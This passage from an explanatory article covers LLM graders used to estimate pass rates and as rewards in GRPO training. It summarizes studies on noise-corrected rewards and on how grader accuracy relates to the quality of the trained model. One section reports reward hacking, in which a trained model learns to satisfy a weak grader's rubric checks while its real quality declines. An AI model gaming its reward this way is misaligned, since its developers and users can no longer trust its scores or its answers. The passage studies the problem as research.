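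That last figure makes the regression look more accurate than it is. Fitting on five models leaves only one to test, so the 1.2 is an average of six single errors, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six. The models were also very similar, with five of the six between 92.8% and 95.4% valid. Guessing that each model equals the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The regression beats that guess, but labelling the five additional models took about 200 person-hours. The regression also assumes that a checker's error rates are the same for every model, which was clearly false in Fiedler's biology test.

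### Verdicts as training rewards

All these corrections apply to averages. In the batch with 82% "yes" verdicts, the formula implies that about 50 of every 82 are wrong, but it doesn't identify which ones. That is enough for reporting a pass rate, but not for deciding whether to publish a particular text or for using each verdict to train a model.

*Rubrics as Rewards* describes how such training works. A small model writes 16 answers to a question, and GPT-4o mini checks each one against 7 to 20 criteria written for that question. An answer's reward is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares the 16 rewards and makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

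In the variant that did best overall, the checker instead read all the criteria and then gave one rating from 1 to 10. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on ratings without a checklist. The score was 32.0% when the model that wrote the criteria had not seen a reference answer. GPT-4o mini was the checker during training and also graded the main results, so some of the reported gains may come from learning to give answers that this particular checker rates highly.

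Correcting the rewards is harder than correcting a pass rate. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the spread. This normalization cancels the correction formula when it is applied to a single yes/no reward, because the formula shifts and scales all the rewards in a group by the same amounts. Gupta and Joshi point out that the correction has to come after normalization. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adjusts the training signal using estimated error rates, and reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

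This works for errors that occur at random, which mostly slow training down. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the model can learn the pattern.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured this on medical questions. At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the checker had newly begun marking as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. With GPT-4o mini as the checker, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, the share stayed between 15% and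 21%, and the HealthBench score kept rising.

A better checker did not make up for gaps in the checklists. Gupta and Joshi found that judges who saw no checklist preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the questions, even when the trained model had learned from the stronger checker. Training had mostly made the answers more complete, while their accuracy, relevance and concision declined. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the model's own answers at both the start and the end of training, because an audit done before training covers texts that the model may no longer produce.

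### Whether more accurate checking gives better results

A much more accurate checker tends to train a better model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which checkers that were right at most 81% of the time made a model worse, while those that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. Smaller differences in accuracy are a poor guide to which checker will train the better model.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026) varied how the checker answers. Two small Qwen models trained on medical and scientific questions, with rewards from either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B. This setup gave 16 comparisons for each change in the answering procedure.

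Replacing yes/no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 for each criterion led to better results in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with GPT-OSS-20B. Yet GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its yes/no verdicts in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy. Ratings probably helped because they produce fewer ties. If all eight answers to a question meet four of five criteria, yes/no verdicts give them the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, whereas ratings might still separate them.

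For other changes, the checker's accuracy and the quality of the trained model moved together more often. Giving each criterion its own request was more accurate than batching them in seven of eight settings, and produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. Asking for the verdict before the reasons gave the best model in 12 of 16 comparisons and the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. This is surprising because reasons written after the verdict can't improve it. The paper suggests that a weak checker asked for reasons first may write a wrong critique and then follow it. Many of the differences between the trained models were about the size of the variation between repeated runs, so the counts are more informative than any single comparison.

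The study's reference labels are a majority vote of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so "accuracy" means agreement with that vote. No humans judged the answers. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the trained models. If it shares a mistake with GPT-OSS-20B, that mistake could count as accuracy in the comparison with the reference labels and as improvement in the grading of the trained models. The finding that accuracy and usefulness can diverge is plausible, but the study can't show by how much.

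The same paper also used checkers without any training. A model wrote several answers and the checker picked the one that best met the criteria. The chosen answer scored higher than a single answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 answers to choose from and 17.2 points with 40. One round of revision based on the checker's feedback also raised scores in all eight settings, by between 1.1 and 22.8 points. The checker had access to the criteria that the grader later used, so the gains would probably be smaller for questions without a checklist.
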